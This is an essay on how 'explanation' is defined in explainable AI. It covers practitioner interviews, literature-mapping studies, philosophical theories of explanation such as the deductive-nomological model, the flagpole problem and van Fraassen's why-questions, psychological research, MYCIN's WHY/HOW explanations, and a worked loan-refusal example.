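Written definitions may differ from what people mean by a word when they use it at work. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people in nine countries who work on explainable language processing, for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Among other questions, they asked each person to define explainability and interpretability and to say how the two differ.

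Seven of the 15 said that the terms are interchangeable. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's output, one of them adding "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". Ten also said that interpretability concerns the model itself, including its internals, regardless of any specific output. Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people must have called the terms interchangeable and still given explainability its own meaning. These answers can be consistent, because people can know the difference between two terms and still use them interchangeably.

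The interviewees described explainability mostly in terms of content and audience. They tended to mention a particular prediction, why the model made it, and the end user who receives the explanation. When Dhaini and colleagues asked why people used explainability methods, the answers included goals such as trust, debugging and compliance with regulations. When asked what makes an explanation useful, people said that it should reflect what the model does, be easy to understand, and contain things like the most important features. The questions largely determined these answers, since anyone asked for their motives will name goals. This limits how far the interviews support the keyword study's similar result, in which content was attached to explanations and goals to the wider enterprise.

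The tools people use may also shape their definitions. All 15 interviewees used perturbation-based methods, which change parts of an input, such as single words in a text, and record how the output changes. These methods explain individual outputs without examining the model's inner workings. Someone who uses them every day could easily come to think that explainability concerns only outputs. Dhaini and colleagues did not test this, and they had no comparison group that used only other methods.

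The sample is small and unlikely to be typical. The researchers contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 were interested, and found the last interviewee through a referral. Each person accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the difference between seven and ten people could easily be due to chance. The interviewees also received the questions beforehand and could have looked up the definitions.

Dhaini and colleagues report that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than academic researchers did. They don't quantify this difference, and they give the number of academics as five in one place and six in another. If the finding holds, a likely reason is that academics read many competing definitions, while practitioners can pick one that suits their work and keep using it.

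Brennen (2020) also found inconsistent terminology in an earlier and larger set of interviews, reported in *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* The study included 40 interviews and two focus groups over nine months. Participants wanted explainable AI for several purposes, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust, and each purpose assumed a different kind of user. Two people who both define explainable AI by its goal could therefore have different goals in mind, but a count of goal words would put them in the same category.

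### What larger counts of papers add

Interviews and hand-picked quotations cover few people, and the larger studies rarely look at definitions, perhaps because there are few to look at. *Position* analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The researchers used a language model to answer 20 questions about each paper, then checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An error rate of about one in eight makes the 11% very rough, and it excludes papers that define their terms only informally. Even so, studies of definitions may leave out a large share of the people who use the words.

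Counting the words themselves has other problems. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) tracked the popularity of the two ideas with one search for "interpretability" and similar words, and another for "explainability", "explainable" and "XAI". It warns that authors often write "interpretability" when they mean what it calls explainability, but not the other way round, so some papers about explainability are counted under interpretability. The second search also combines two of the three terms that Zhang and colleagues tried to separate.

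Several studies map who cites whom. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) analyses a network of 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cited them. It identifies 28 clusters and groups them into nine research communities. Work on explainable systems in AI and machine learning was relatively isolated from work in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Recent research on interpretable machine learning also had few connections to the explanation research of the 1970s and 1980s. To find the core papers, Abdul and colleagues had to search for "intelligible", "scrutable" and "glass box" as well as "explainable", because different communities used different words for similar things.

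Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and found that authors had begun to converge on the same keywords, even though many of their communities seldom interact or publish in the same places. Philosophers of XAI and computer scientists also differ in which philosophy papers they cite most. When computer scientists who work on XAI cite legal scholarship, 44% of the citations go to a single article. Shared keywords are therefore weak evidence that authors mean the same thing. Because Jacovi's search combines "explainability", "interpretability" and "XAI", it can't show whether the three terms differ. He also describes the search as biased towards computer science.

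The latest map of the literature still shows this division. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) examined 3,628 articles from 2017 to 2025 with "explainable AI", its long form or "XAI" in the title, and traced which groups of references each topic draws on. Work on brain tumours and work on plant diseases draw on the same group, although the two fields have little else in common. Work on financial fraud and on remote sensing draws on another. The division seems to follow the technique. Research on Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, also draws on the first group, while research on Shapley explanations, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, draws on the second. The community that matters for a definition may therefore be the people who use the same tool rather than everyone in the same discipline, as the interviews also suggest.

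Calderon and Reichart come closest to measuring what different fields count as an explanation. They retrieved 14,676 papers on interpreting language-processing systems and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 2,009. The same model recorded what kind of method each remaining paper used. In a check of 100 papers, more than 90% of the model's labels for each property were correct.

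Calderon and Reichart found large differences between fields. In health care, 66.5% of the papers explained individual cases, compared with a quarter in neuroscience. They attribute this to different needs, since a patient wants to know about one diagnosis, while a neuroscientist wants to learn how language processing works in general. Papers that explain how a model's internal parts work were about five times as common in natural language processing as in other fields.

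The kind of explanation also changed quickly with technology. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 in fields other than language processing, 49% of those that used large language models had the model explain itself in ordinary language. Only 6% of the other papers used such explanations. The keyword study stops in early 2024, so its definitions may mostly describe an older kind of explanation, such as a list of features.

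These figures are about methods, and a neuroscientist and a doctor could use different methods while accepting the same definition. For example, the definition "information that shows why a system gave its output" would fit most of these methods. Calderon and Reichart found that the content of explanations varies by field, which is a reason to expect definitions to vary too, but they did not code any definitions.

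### Term or community?

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argued in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that researchers disagree about "explainable" and "interpretable" because they belong to distinct communities with different intentions. Most later evidence supports this, at least for this pair of words. Reviews from different fields relate the two terms differently, and nearly half of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees saw no need to distinguish them. Readers can learn little from an author's choice of "explainability" over "interpretability" unless they know the author's field or definition.

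In extreme cases, a term can identify its users more than its subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", a name for research on the inner workings of neural networks. The strict technical use requires a claim about causes inside the network, while the loose one covers any study of its internals. Of the two cultural uses, one refers to work by a particular community that grew out of AI safety research, and the other to interpretability research as a whole. Two papers that use the same method could therefore be labelled differently because of who wrote them. They support this account with a history of the communities involved, but don't count how often each use occurs.

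The contrast between explanation and explainable AI is less likely to come mainly from differences between research communities, because the two terms name different kinds of thing whatever the author's field. Community still plays some part. Removing the recommender-system words "recommendation" and "item" shrinks the keyword study's gap in content words between the two terms by about a sixth. The recommender-systems community's share of the gap could be larger, because removing those words doesn't remove its other habits of definition.

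None of these studies varied both the term and the community, so nobody can yet say precisely how much each contributes. To find out, researchers would have to collect definitions of all three terms from each of several communities, such as recommender systems, medical imaging and human–computer interaction, and code them by hand. The difference would be due to the term if definitions of explanation emphasised content in every community, and to the community if they did so only among researchers on recommender systems.

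## What explanation meant before AI

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) defined scientific explanation in detail several years before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". The definition covered only what an explanation contains. Some later philosophers thought it required the wrong content, while others thought no definition could succeed if it left out the person asking. Psychologists studied how people explain things to one another and what they gain by it. Very little of this work was about machines, but Miller later brought much of it into AI.

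### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The heat first expands the glass tube, which leaves more room for the mercury and lowers its surface. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands much more than the glass did, so the column rises.

This explanation contains two kinds of statement. Some describe particular conditions, such as that the tube is made of glass and that the water is hot. Others state general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. The general pattern is:

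Conditions: C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ

Laws: L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ

Therefore: E, a description of the phenomenon

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". The conditions and laws are the explanans, and E is the explanandum. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the explanandum was therefore a sentence, whereas XAI researchers usually mean what the sentence describes, such as the refusal of a loan.

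A sound explanation had to meet four requirements:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- People can test the explanans by experiment or observation, at least in principle.
- The sentences in the explanans are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered weakening the last requirement so that the available evidence need only strongly support the explanans. But then an explanation could be correct for a time and stop being correct when new evidence arrived. They argued that in ordinary usage, people would say such an explanation had never been correct.

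The requirements don't refer to anyone who asks for the explanation or understands it, and they apply equally to predictions. Someone who already knows that the mercury dropped and rose can use the argument to explain it, and someone who doesn't can use the same argument to predict it. Hempel and Oppenheim called this difference pragmatic, and concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

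Most everyday explanations fail this test. People say a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone. Hempel and Oppenheim treated such explanations as incomplete. They took the same view of newspaper reports that blamed a 1946 collapse in cotton prices on a large speculator who began to sell. The reports relied on unstated regularities about supply and demand and about how people act to protect their money.

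The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 that almost all later philosophical work on scientific explanation goes back to this essay, though philosophers ignored it for a decade. Hempel later extended the model to statistical laws. In one of the new types of explanation, the premises make the explanandum highly probable but don't entail it.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Suppose a flagpole is 12 metres tall and the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle. That tangent is about 0.75, so the shadow is about 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 metres long. The height, the angle and the laws of light entail the length of the shadow, and they seem to explain it.

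The calculation also works backwards. The length of the shadow, the angle and the same laws entail that the pole is 16 × 0.75 = 12 metres tall. This deduction meets all four requirements too, since it is valid, needs the laws, and has premises that are testable and true. Yet the length of the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 12 metres tall. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), credits Sylvain Bromberger with making this problem clear in the early 1960s.

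The bank's scoring formula has the same feature. An income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 entail a score of 24. The score and the income also entail the balance, but the score is not why the customer has $4,000 in the bank.

Other counterexamples involve irrelevant facts. If a magician casts a spell on table salt and the salt then dissolves in water, one can deduce this from the apparent law that all salt under a spell dissolves in water, but the spell had nothing to do with it. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) repeats a similar case from Salmon, in which a man named Peter takes birth-control pills for months and does not become pregnant.

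The model also excludes explanations that people accept. The best-known example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. If a mayor develops paresis, the syphilis seems to explain it, even though a doctor who knew about the syphilis should have predicted that the mayor would not develop paresis. Historians also explain events with narratives that nobody can turn into deductions from laws.

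Hempel answered the historians by distinguishing what someone says on a particular occasion from the full argument behind it. He held that a narrative can give partial information about that argument. This is a reasonable defence of incomplete explanations, but it does not help with the flagpole example, where the faulty deduction is already complete.

### Causal accounts

An obvious response is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel and Oppenheim called their pattern causal explanation, but they meant only that laws connect conditions of one kind with events of another. The laws of light connect the two lengths in both directions, so this response requires a stronger notion of cause.

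Salmon looked for it in physical processes, such as the passage of light past the pole. On his view, explanations have a direction because causes do. His view also accounts for the barometer. People can predict a storm from a falling reading, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes Salmon's position as "ontic", meaning that it identifies an explanation with the states of affairs themselves. Words are necessary to communicate the explanation, but the wording can vary. On this view, a letter from the bank would, strictly speaking, report an explanation rather than be one.

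David Lewis proposed a looser account in 1986, which the online guide *Causal Explanation* calls the most popular one. In his account, explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The flagpole is part of the shadow's causal history, but not the reverse. Syphilis is part of the causal history of the mayor's paresis, however improbable the paresis was. But any event's causal history is enormous. The shadow's includes the formation of the sun and the invention of flags, so the explainer has to choose what to mention.

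James Woodward's interventionist account gives a more practical test. An explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which he calls w-questions. If someone cuts the pole to 9 metres, the shadow shrinks to 12 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end leaves the pole 12 metres tall. So the shadow's length depends on the pole's height, but not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* add that many true claims about single events answer w-questions without stating a law, and so count as explanations on this account. The burst tyre could therefore explain the accident.

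Kitcher tried to show why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, without treating causation as basic. He argued that scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. One pattern, which traces how an object came to have its size, works for flagpoles, trees and planets. Deriving heights from shadows would require another pattern, which fails for objects in the dark because they cast no shadows.

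Woodward's test seems the most convincing of these answers, because it gives the right result for the flagpole and shows how to check that result. But all of the answers share Hempel and Oppenheim's assumption that the main task is to say what an explanation should contain. Lewis's account comes closest to dropping that assumption, because a causal history does not by itself determine which part someone should hear about.

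### An answer to a question

*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The wording usually leaves part of the question unstated. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than the pear, in which case the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Or they may want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, in which case the answer has to give his motives. In Kitcher's example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs at all.

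Van Fraassen represented a why-question as three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the statement that the question presupposes, such as "Adam ate the apple". X is the contrast class, a set containing the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason would count as an answer. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A bears the relation R to the topic and its alternatives. It states that the topic is true, the alternatives are false and A is true, and the word "because" adds only that A is relevant.

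Two questions can share a topic and contrast class and still call for different reasons. Van Fraassen asks why the blood circulates through the body. One answer is that the heart pumps it, and another is that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Aristotle would have called the first an efficient cause (what brings something about) and the second a final cause (what it is for). Which answer is better depends on the asker's interest.

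The setting also determines whether a question deserves an answer. Van Fraassen said that a question arises if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and its alternatives are false, and does not rule out every possible answer. For example, someone can ask why a man developed paresis when his brothers did not, and the answer is that he had syphilis. But if they ask why he developed it when other people with untreated syphilis did not, medical knowledge offers no answer. On van Fraassen's account, a doctor should reject that question.

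Van Fraassen judged an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. He describes a case with 1,000 possible outcomes, in which the one that happened and nine others each start with a probability of 9.9%. The answer lowers the probability of the actual outcome to 9%, but lowers those of the other nine to less than 0.1%, so the actual outcome now stands out from all the others. Van Fraassen admitted that he had no precise formula for weighing these considerations, and was less confident about this part of his theory than about his analysis of the questions.

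He concluded that explanation is a relation between "theory, fact, and context", and that philosophers had been wrong to treat it as a relation between only a theory and a fact. Ordinary descriptive information becomes an explanation when someone uses it to answer a particular question.

### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein, another philosopher who took context seriously, began with the act of explaining. He regarded it as an illocutionary act, something a person does in saying something, such as promising or warning. "The road is icy" can be a warning to a driver or an explanation of a crash. On Achinstein's account, someone who says it to explain the crash intends to make the crash understandable by giving the listener a correct answer to the question of why it happened.

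This defines explaining by the speaker's intention that listeners understand, so a physics teacher can explain refraction to a class that doesn't understand a word of it. Under a definition that required the listeners to understand, the teacher would only have tried to explain. The distinction matters for any definition that mentions understanding, because a researcher can more easily check whether listeners understood than whether the speaker meant them to.

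Achinstein did not think explanation depended only on intentions and contexts. According to Cani, Achinstein discussed Ernest Rutherford's explanation of the scattering of alpha and beta particles, which described the structure of atoms. The explanation succeeded partly because physicists of the time believed they should look for the answer in the microscopic structure of matter. One can accept this and still hold that Rutherford was describing real atoms.

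### Whether context can settle relevance

Van Fraassen thought his theory also solved the flagpole problem. If relevance depends on context, he argued, a change of context should sometimes reverse the direction of an explanation. He wrote a short story to show this. A visitor to a French estate complains that a tower casts its shadow over the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 to honour an ancestor who had greeted Marie Antoinette there. He made it 175 feet high because the queen would have been 175 years old. In this account, the height explains the shadow. That night a maid gives a different account. The Chevalier had killed a servant he loved, and vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he had declared his love. The tower had to be tall enough to do this, so the shadow explains the height.

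Kitcher objects that the maid's answer works only because it tells the visitor about the Chevalier's plans. The Chevalier wanted a shadow of a certain length before the tower existed, and this desire caused him to build it so high. The story doesn't explain why the original deduction, which contains only a shadow, an angle and the laws of light, fails to explain the height of a pole. Kitcher seems right. Causal accounts handle the story easily, because the Chevalier's wish is a cause and the later shadow is an effect. Cani, who defends van Fraassen, concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem and did not solve it in its original form.

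Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, raised a more general objection. Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limits on the relevance relation, so any truth can explain any other. To see how, take his example of a warped electrical conductor:

1. Let the topic be "this conductor is warped", and let the only alternative be that it is not warped.
2. Let A be any other truth, such as "Paris is in France".
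3. Define R as a relation that holds only between A and this topic with this alternative.
4. The question arises, because everyone agrees that the conductor is warped and nobody denies that Paris is in France.
5. The only direct answer is that the conductor is warped because Paris is in France.

Kitcher and Salmon also gave a less artificial example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions then appears to qualify as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon thought that van Fraassen had to either limit what counts as relevant or let any true statement count as an explanation. If he set limits, he would have to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what people observe, which his philosophy of science denies.

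Lloyd and Anderson reply that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked a limit van Fraassen stated outside the formal definition: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the asker's interests then select among them. Since astronomers and doctors do not accept that the stars influence deaths, they should reject the question about Kennedy. Lloyd and Anderson also deny that this concedes anything to Kitcher and Salmon. People can find out which relations are objective only through the scientific theories they accept, so a stronger notion of objectivity would not change how anyone gives or judges explanations.

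The reply excludes astrology and the location of Paris, but it also implies that the stars would have been a legitimate answer in a community whose best science included astrology. Van Fraassen could accept that, because he was describing how people use theories to answer questions. Those who want to say that such an answer was never an explanation, as Hempel and Oppenheim said of answers with false premises, need to appeal to something more than the context.

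The flagpole is a harder case for Lloyd and Anderson's reply, because deducing the pole's height from its shadow uses the same scientific laws of light as deducing the shadow's length from the pole. Accepted science can exclude the first deduction as an explanation only if it includes the claim that poles cause shadows. Van Fraassen can allow scientists to accept such claims, but then the causal claim determines which fact is relevant, and the context only makes that claim available.

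The two approaches work better together than separately. Kitcher himself thought that van Fraassen's treatment of questions was valuable, and that philosophers could combine it with a proper account of relevance. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) starts by assuming only that "why" and "because" communicate dependence relations, typically causal ones. It argues that several familiar features of explanation then follow from how conversation ordinarily works, so the definition doesn't need to include them.

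### How people choose what to say

Psychologists reached a similar view by studying how people explain everyday events. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) argues that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People compare what happened with a case where it did not happen, and cite a factor that differs between the two.

People often explain an event by comparing it with what normally happens. Hilton takes an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which a train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. The train usually travels at that speed with that load, so people say the bent rail caused the crash and treat the speed and weight as background.

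Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, tested this idea with short descriptions of events. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else who dances with Linda trips over her too, and Ralph has almost always done so before. Participants concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. In another, Sally buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone buys something there, and Sally does so at almost every other supermarket. The pattern of information was equivalent, but participants said that nothing special explained Sally's purchase. They already knew that most shoppers buy something and that most dancers don't trip.

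People also have to fit their answers to the conversation. Hilton applies the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative speech, under which a remark should be true, informative, relevant and clear. A true explanation can therefore still be bad if it is uninformative, irrelevant or unclear. Hilton tested this in experiments in 1989, using two stories by the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth.

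Hilton used two stories to examine how added information changed participants' judgments of an explanation. In the first, the explanation is that a factory caused a worker's lung cancer. The worker sues his employer because the cancer rate at the factory is nine times the rate in comparable industries, but the company's lawyers then point out that he smokes heavily and has a family history of lung cancer. In the second, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks, and the explanation is that the hammer broke it. Participants then learn that this was part of a routine test at a watch factory.

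| Judgment of the original explanation | Cancer: he smokes and has a family history | Watch: the blow was a routine test |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the event | less | no reduction |
| True | less | no change |
| Informative and relevant | less | less |
| Good | less | less |

In the cancer story, the new information suggests a rival cause, so participants had reason to doubt the explanation. In the watch story, participants still believed that the hammer had broken the watch, but they thought this was a worse explanation than before. If every watch in the factory gets the same blow, the hammer doesn't explain why this one broke when others survived, whereas a fault in the glass would.

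This result is hard to reconcile with a definition based only on content, because the same true sentence was a better explanation in one setting than in another. But the evidence is limited, because Hilton's review does not report how many people took part or how large the changes were, and two stories are too few to show how often context matters this much. Defenders of Hempel and Oppenheim could also say that the participants were judging what is useful to say, and that the full explanation still includes the hammer.

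Two later experiments by Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, examined how people explain events to particular listeners. Explainers tended to mention the necessary condition that the person asking did not know about. They also explained the same event differently to someone who knew different things. People who closely monitor how they come across to others were no more likely to adapt their explanations, and if anything were less likely to.

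### What explanations are for

Hilton's work concerns what makes an explanation suitable for a listener. Lombrozo, in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), examines what explanations do for the person who thinks about them. Explanations bring a feeling of understanding, and philosophers and social psychologists have argued that they also help people predict and control events. Lombrozo adds a broader function, guiding reasoning from known cases to new ones. For example, someone who explains a forest fire by lightning treats the lightning as important and ignores that it was a Tuesday, so they can judge which other forests are at risk.

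An experiment by Rehder illustrates this with an invented species, the Kehoe ant. Participants learned that one ant had a certain property and judged whether another ant would have it too. Without an explanation, they relied on how similar the two ants were. When Rehder told them which feature caused the property, they almost ignored similarity and looked for that feature in the other ant.

Explaining can also help people learn when nobody else needs the explanation. Amsterlaw and Wellman studied children, mostly three-year-olds, who could not yet predict the behaviour of someone with a false belief. For example, a bear puts an object somewhere, and someone moves it while the bear naps. Young children tend to say that the bear will look for it in its new location. One group worked through 24 such problems over 12 sessions and had to explain each correct answer after hearing it. A second group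 received the same number of problems and answers, but in fewer sessions, and explained only half of them. A third group took only the tests before and after.

The children who explained every answer did significantly better on the final test than the other two groups, and only they solved a kind of problem that had not appeared in training. Lombrozo attributes this to explaining, because the second group received the same amount of feedback and learned no more than the third. But the second group's training took place over fewer sessions, and spreading practice out often improves learning. Explaining probably still accounts for some of the improvement, since in other studies explaining the material to oneself worked better than reading it twice or thinking aloud.

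An explanation can have these benefits and still be wrong. Lombrozo warns that explanations based on false beliefs can spread error, because people base further conclusions on them. The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable guide, because people who explain something by its purpose can feel that they understand it regardless of what mechanism produced it.

People who were not trying to define explainable AI had thus already disagreed about the content, context and goals of explanation. XAI researchers who define an explanation by the reasons and features it contains continue only one part of this tradition, which runs from Hempel and Oppenheim to the causal accounts. The keyword study cannot show whether they chose that part deliberately. Defining an explanation by the question it answers has a precedent in van Fraassen, and defining it by the understanding it is meant to produce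 has one in Achinstein. Hempel and Oppenheim also recognized that explaining differs from predicting in what people already know, but they set that difference aside because they were studying the logic of scientific arguments.

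## Which content counts as an explanation of an AI system

AI researchers had to decide what an explanation should contain once their programs began giving advice. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, an expert system that applied if-then rules from human specialists, to advise doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. MYCIN could accurately report which rules it was using, but some of its developers came to think that people needed more than the rules. Most models later built with machine learning have no readable rules to report.

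### Reading back the rules

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule as LISP code. The group then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another, HOW.

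*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays a reply that the information will help determine the organism's category, and lists what is already established about the organism, including its staining test result, rod shape and use of oxygen. It then prints the rest of rule 37, which is that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family.

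If the doctor enters WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW moves down, to the basis for a conclusion. If the doctor asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about oxygen, it cites rule 27, and if the doctor asks about the staining test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

These explanations could not contradict the program, because they came directly from its rules and its record of the session. A bank with such a system could tell an applicant exactly which rule led to a refusal.

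### The reasons behind the rules

The limits became clear when researchers tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Neither fact is in the rule, so MYCIN could not mention them. It also couldn't explain why it pursued one possibility before another. Often the only reason was that someone had entered one rule earlier.

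Adding the missing reasons raises the question of where to stop. Clancey expands the tetracycline rule into several steps and notes that each could be expanded again, down to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. Clancey concludes that a satisfying explanation has to connect with something the learner already understands.

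Clancey reports that doctors, too, very often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. Some of the reasons that students learned were false. Teachers had long told them that "bacteria eat glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid.

In *XPLAIN* (1983), Swartout found the same gap in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if a patient's calcium level was above 10, but not the medical reason for doing so. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous change in rhythm. Swartout compares such a program to someone who follows a cake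 recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout solved this by having another program write the adviser and record its reasons. This program started with the general goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. At each step it combined medical facts with principles such as "if a patient has a condition that makes a drug more dangerous, reduce the dose". When a doctor later asked why the adviser had asked for the calcium level, XPLAIN could look up the facts and principles behind that step.

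This method works only if a person or program used the reasons to write the rules. Machine-learning models are usually not built that way. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody has to state why a low bank balance should count against an applicant.

### Five letters to one applicant

Definitions of explanation differ in the content they require. Palacio and colleagues list several earlier definitions in a table. Montavon's refers to contributing features, another calls an explanation an "assignment of causal responsibility", a third calls it an interpretable approximation of a complex model, and a fourth mentions a reason or justification. Miller also requires a contrast with something that did not happen.

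The refused loan shows how much these differ. The scoring formula introduced earlier gives 0.4 points per thousand dollars of income and 1 point per thousand dollars in the applicant's account. The applicant earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, so she scores 24, but the bank requires 34.

| Content | What the bank could write | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Influential features | "The main factors were your income and your account balance." | How each factor counted, and how much it would have to change |
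| Causal account | "Your income gave you 20 points and your balance 4. Our software refuses anyone with fewer than 34." | Why the bank uses these weights and this threshold |
| Contrast | "We refused you instead of approving you because you had $4,000 and not $14,000." | The part that income played |
| Justification | "People with small savings default more often." | Whether the model used savings at all |
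| Approximate model | "We generally refuse people with less than $10,000 in their account." | Income, and the cases in which the rule is wrong |

Even the list of main features depends on how "main" is defined. An extra thousand dollars in the account adds more to the score than an extra thousand in income, so gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input, would rank balance first. Now suppose that the average applicant earns $65,000 and has a balance of $9,000. Compared with that average, this applicant loses 0.4 × 15 = 6 points through her income and 5 through her balance, so Shapley values, for a simple formula like this one, would rank income first.

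Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) complain in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that much research consists of defining importance in one of these ways and building an algorithm to calculate it, without asking whether the result is a good explanation. In the example, both rankings are correct, but neither ranking shows the applicant which one she needs.

A causal explanation can cover why the system produced its output or why the outcome it predicts happens in the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The answers can differ because a model can predict well from a proxy, an input that tends to occur with the real cause but isn't itself a cause. If the applicant borrowed $10,000 from her sister for a week, her score would rise to 34 and the bank would approve the loan, but she would be no more likely to repay it.

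A contrastive explanation depends on which alternative the applicant has in mind. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and reports a distinction between three kinds of comparison. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, why it refused her but approved a colleague, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. If the colleague has the same income but a balance of $15,000, a good answer to the second question mentions only the balance, although a higher income would also have secured her the loan. An answer that covers only the difference is easier to give than a full causal account. But people often leave the foil unstated, so the bank may have to guess which comparison the applicant means.

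A bank can also choose its contrasts dishonestly. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that truthfully tells a woman she would have received a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request, but deliberately withholds that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

The approximate rule could do more direct harm. If the applicant saved until she had $10,000, her score would be 20 + 10 = 30, and the bank would refuse her again. Someone with an income of $80,000 and a balance of $5,000 would score 37 and be approved, although the rule predicts a refusal. Palacio and colleagues cite research showing that even more sophisticated approximations, such as the popular methods LIME and SHAP, which approximate a model with a simpler one, can easily give misleading explanations of a model built to deceive.

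### Whether a justification explains

Researchers disagree about whether a justification counts as an explanation. Swartout treats justifications as explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms. Miller separates the two because a justification need not describe how the system made its decision.

The dispute is about faithfulness, which *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) defines as how well an explanation describes the underlying model. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender cites "employment stability" although its model does not use it. That explanation is unfaithful even if people with stable jobs do repay more often, but it may still be convincing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, warns that faithful explanations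 are not necessarily the ones people find plausible.

A justification can show that a decision was reasonable without explaining why the system made it. For example, a bank might justify its model's refusal of a loan by saying that people with small savings default more often. If the bank replaced the model with a coin toss and the applicant was still refused, that statement would be just as true and would support the refusal equally well. A faithful explanation would have to change, because the refusal would now depend only on the coin.

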